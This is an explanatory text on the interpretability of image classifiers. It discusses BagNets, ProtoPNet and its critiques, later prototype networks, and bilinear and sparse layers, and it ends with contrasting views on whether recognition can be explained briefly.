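In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 convolutions, which do not combine neighbouring positions. Each final feature therefore depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, in the versions named BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33.

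The score for category c is

s_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · φ(p)

where p runs over the N patches in the picture, φ(p) is a list of 2,048 features that the network computes from patch p alone, and w_c is a fixed list of weights for the category. Each patch therefore contributes a definite amount to each category, and the network averages these amounts.

This simple form works well. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-by-33 patches, each covering only about 2% of a 224-by-224 picture, the figure was 87.6%. That leaves an error of 12.4%, nearly twice InceptionV1's 6.67%. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 pictures per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

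The rule makes exact predictions. If two changes to a picture are more than a patch-width apart, their effects on a score add. For example, if covering a flamingo's beak lowers the score by 2 and covering its feet lowers it by 1, covering both will lower it by 3. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary picture of a bicycle, because the rule does not require a frame or a saddle.

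The patches also show what evidence the network uses. BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and sometimes confuse them with storks. In one photograph, BagNet-33 mistook green cucumber for a Granny Smith apple, and the most influential patches did show apple-like edges.

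But the content of the rule is still in φ, which a deep network computes. The formula shows that a beak patch adds evidence for "flamingo", but not how the network computes that patch's high score from the colours of its 1,089 pixels. No one could write φ out as a table either, because even a 9-by-9 patch contains 243 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which gives about 10⁵⁸⁵ possible patches. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for the way their network combines evidence from patches.

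How much each patch contributes may matter less than which patches contribute. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every contribution with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points at some thresholds. The rule is then even simpler, since it only counts the patches that support each category, but explaining why a patch passes the threshold is just as hard.

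### Whether ordinary networks add up patches

Brendel and Bethge looked for similar behaviour in several standard networks, because finding a readable rule in a purpose-built network does not show that ordinary ones follow it. BagNet-33's scores had a 0.88 correlation with those of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They also scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local textures but destroys objects' overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled photographs much harder to recognise.

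They then covered parts of each picture, first one at a time and then all at once, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the combined effect. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, as expected if the network were adding up patches. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions, so a sum of patches describes them less well.

Some of those interactions may come from circuits that depend on position, such as the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1. A BagNet with patches smaller than a head cannot require the head to be on the correct side of the neck. An ordinary network's circuits may depend on the arrangement of parts even if its scores agree with a BagNet's on most photographs, because most photographs show heads and necks in their usual places. This agreement makes the sum of patches a useful approximation, but only tests with rearranged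 parts can show where it fails.

### A network that compares birds with prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which was built at Duke University to give reasons for its answers. It compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. The team trained and tested it on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Duke Today's *This A.I. Birdwatcher Lets You ‘See’ Through the Eyes of a Machine* adds that nobody told the network what a beak or a wing feather is.

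The network identifies a bird as follows:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, each a list of up to 512 numbers.
2. The network compares every vector with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the vector of a patch from a training photograph of that species.
3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, wherever in the photograph it occurs.
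4. It multiplies the similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

The similarity between a vector z and a prototype p is

log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance between them and ε is a very small number. In one example, the head of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype from its own species and 1.447 to a prototype from Brewer's sparrow. The formula turns these into squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

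The result is an explanation in familiar terms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird that the network classifies as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of that species. Chen and colleagues stress that the network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, whereas many other methods fit an explanation to a network after training.

ProtoPNet correctly identified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the birds in cropped photographs, depending on which of six sets of convolutional layers it used. Two of the six versions were more accurate than the same network without prototypes, and the largest loss was 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%.

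ProtoPNet resembles mechanism C in form, with 2,000 stored patterns instead of three. The network compares vectors, and its convolutional layers determine which patches have similar vectors. The pictures attached to the patterns make the content look readable too, but they are not what the network compares. In a footnote on an early version of this work, Brendel and Bethge commented that two images can be close in such a vector space without sharing any feature a person would recognise.

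### When the match is not what it seems

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this possibility on three ProtoPNets. They added noise too faint for people to see to parts of correctly classified bird photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 levels. The network still classified the species correctly, but in one example a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had originally matched the head.

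Because someone had to design that noise, the second experiment used a more ordinary disturbance, JPEG compression, which is a common way to reduce the size of image files. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, strongly compressed their photographs, and trained new networks on the mixed collection. When they showed the networks uncompressed photographs of those 100 species, similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. The networks had learned to rely partly on traces of compression, which a user could not have known from seeing a head matched with a head.

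Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are often useful. They also report that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Experiments with people found a similar gap on ordinary photographs. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate how similar matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06. They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 73.2% of its correct answers, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. When asked to pick the correct answer from four by comparing the explanations, they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

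*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these experiments. People give unreliable answers when asked to rate something as vague as similarity, and participants did not see the similarity values the network uses. Most were also not bird experts, since Kim and colleagues recruited them online. These objections weaken the conclusion that the explanations fail to help people. They matter less for the compression experiment, which did not depend on ratings.

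Even a match that people agree with is an incomplete explanation. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks and related work, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note that a match does not show whether shape, colour or texture made the patches similar. The blue-bird researcher would face this problem if a network matched her bird's wing with a stored blue wing. The match might depend on the blue, the wing's outline or the texture of its feathers. She could test this by recolouring the wing and then blurring its texture, but she could not learn it from the network's explanation alone.

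### Recent prototype networks

Newer designs have done more to improve accuracy and reduce repetition than to clarify what a match means. In an example from *Diverse by Design* (2026), five of ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to background and several others repeat the same wing pattern. The paper's own method encourages prototypes to cover different parts of the bird and reaches 81.7% accuracy on the same 200 species.

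*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 200 species five channels of its own, for a total of 1,000. At every position in the picture, the channels' activations sum to 1, so one patch cannot strongly support several channels. The network takes each channel's highest value across the picture, scales the list of values to length 1, and chooses the species whose five values have the largest sum.

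This network identified 85.6% of the birds, compared with 84.2% for the same convolutional network without the readable final step. Across five collections of photographs and nine underlying networks, using the readable step matched or improved accuracy in 39 of 45 comparisons, and the largest loss was 1 percentage point. With only one channel per category, average accuracy fell below that of the ordinary network, apparently because a single stored part was not enough to describe most categories.

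A readable final step therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least in tests where a network distinguishes similar species or models. But the convolutional layers still determine which patch activates a channel, and Carretero and colleagues do not explain how. Their network also shares no channels between species. It might learn one channel for the blue of a blue jay and another for the blue of an indigo bunting, and its final step would not show that they measure the same thing.

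The label problem also applies here. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes that training does not tie the prototypes in such networks to human concepts, so they may capture recurring visual patterns instead. A channel that always picks out a bird's eye might be responding to the eye itself or to any small dark circle on a pale background.

These networks and BagNets show that a simple final rule can support good recognition, which suggests that accuracy does not require a hopelessly complicated way of combining evidence. Ordinary networks may still combine evidence differently. The readable designs also leave the argument from compression unanswered, because most of their information about how birds look is in layers that nobody has explained.

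### Layers with readable weights

Another approach is to make the hidden layers themselves easier to read. In an ordinary layer, the ReLU makes the effect of a weight depend on the other inputs. A bilinear layer has no such threshold. Each of its units multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs:

y = (u · x)(v · x) = Σ_i Σ_j u_i v_j x_i x_j

The products u_i v_j form a table of how each pair of inputs affects the output, and this table is the same for every picture. If one sum measures blue and the other measures bird, the unit gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a blue bird and 0 for a brown bird or a blue wall. A reader can see directly from the weights that the unit responds only when both features are present.

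A table can still be too long to read. With 768 inputs, there are about 295,000 different pairs for each output. Linear algebra can rewrite any such table as a sum of squares, and the description is short if a few of the squares account for most of the output. For the blue-bird unit, two squares are enough:

blue × bird = ¼(blue + bird)² − ¼(blue − bird)²

Bilinear layers are easier to read only when taken one at a time. Two in a row involve products of up to four inputs, and twelve involve products of up to 4,096. The researcher would still have to understand the intermediate quantities and explain the network layer by layer.

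Weight-sparse networks are trained so that most of their weights are zero, which means each unit depends on only a few others. A unit with four inputs is much easier to describe than one with 5,000, as long as the four inputs have clear meanings. The version of AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues pruned is a step towards this, because its training favoured fewer connections. Sparse weights would also make a long description easier to read in parts, because each rule would refer to few others. But a network with fewer connections can compute fewer things, so too strict a limit may lower its accuracy.

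A bilinear or sparse network that distinguishes 200 species still has to store how they differ, and neither design makes that information shorter. Either design could organise the information so that it is easier to find.

### Three positions

A short principle for recognising birds may exist even though nobody has found one. The search has been brief, and multiplication modulo a prime looked complicated until someone sorted the numbers in the right order. In physics, temperature and pressure summarise the motion of vast numbers of atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. Curve detectors are nearly interchangeable, but species detectors do not appear to be. A page of code that started from pixels and matched a trained blue-bird detector on new photographs would show that a short description of that detector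 exists, but failing to find such code would not show that none exists.

Olah's position requires only that people can understand a detector one portion at a time. A bird detector may need a long description, with a separate rule for each part, and still meet this requirement. The dog-head circuit and the readable final steps of prototype networks suggest what some of those portions might look like. For natural categories, Olah's position is more plausible than a single short principle, because a description can include many particular facts and still be readable. That position would fail if the portions depended on one another so heavily that nobody could understand any of them separately.

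Lillicrap and Kording would rather explain how a network learns. Knowing how a network was trained helps people build other networks, while a list of its trained weights is of little use beyond its existing task. Training can also explain behaviour that a network's own explanations hide. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, similarity dropped when compression was absent. The matched pictures of birds do not explain the drop, but the fact that half the species had compressed training photographs does.

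But a network can usually learn to recognise a category from any of several features in its training photographs. The photographs of tench contained the fish, the fingers and the green background together, and a network could have used any of them. Fingers were useful evidence because they appeared with the fish, but Brendel and Bethge had to look at the evidence from individual patches to find out that the network used them.
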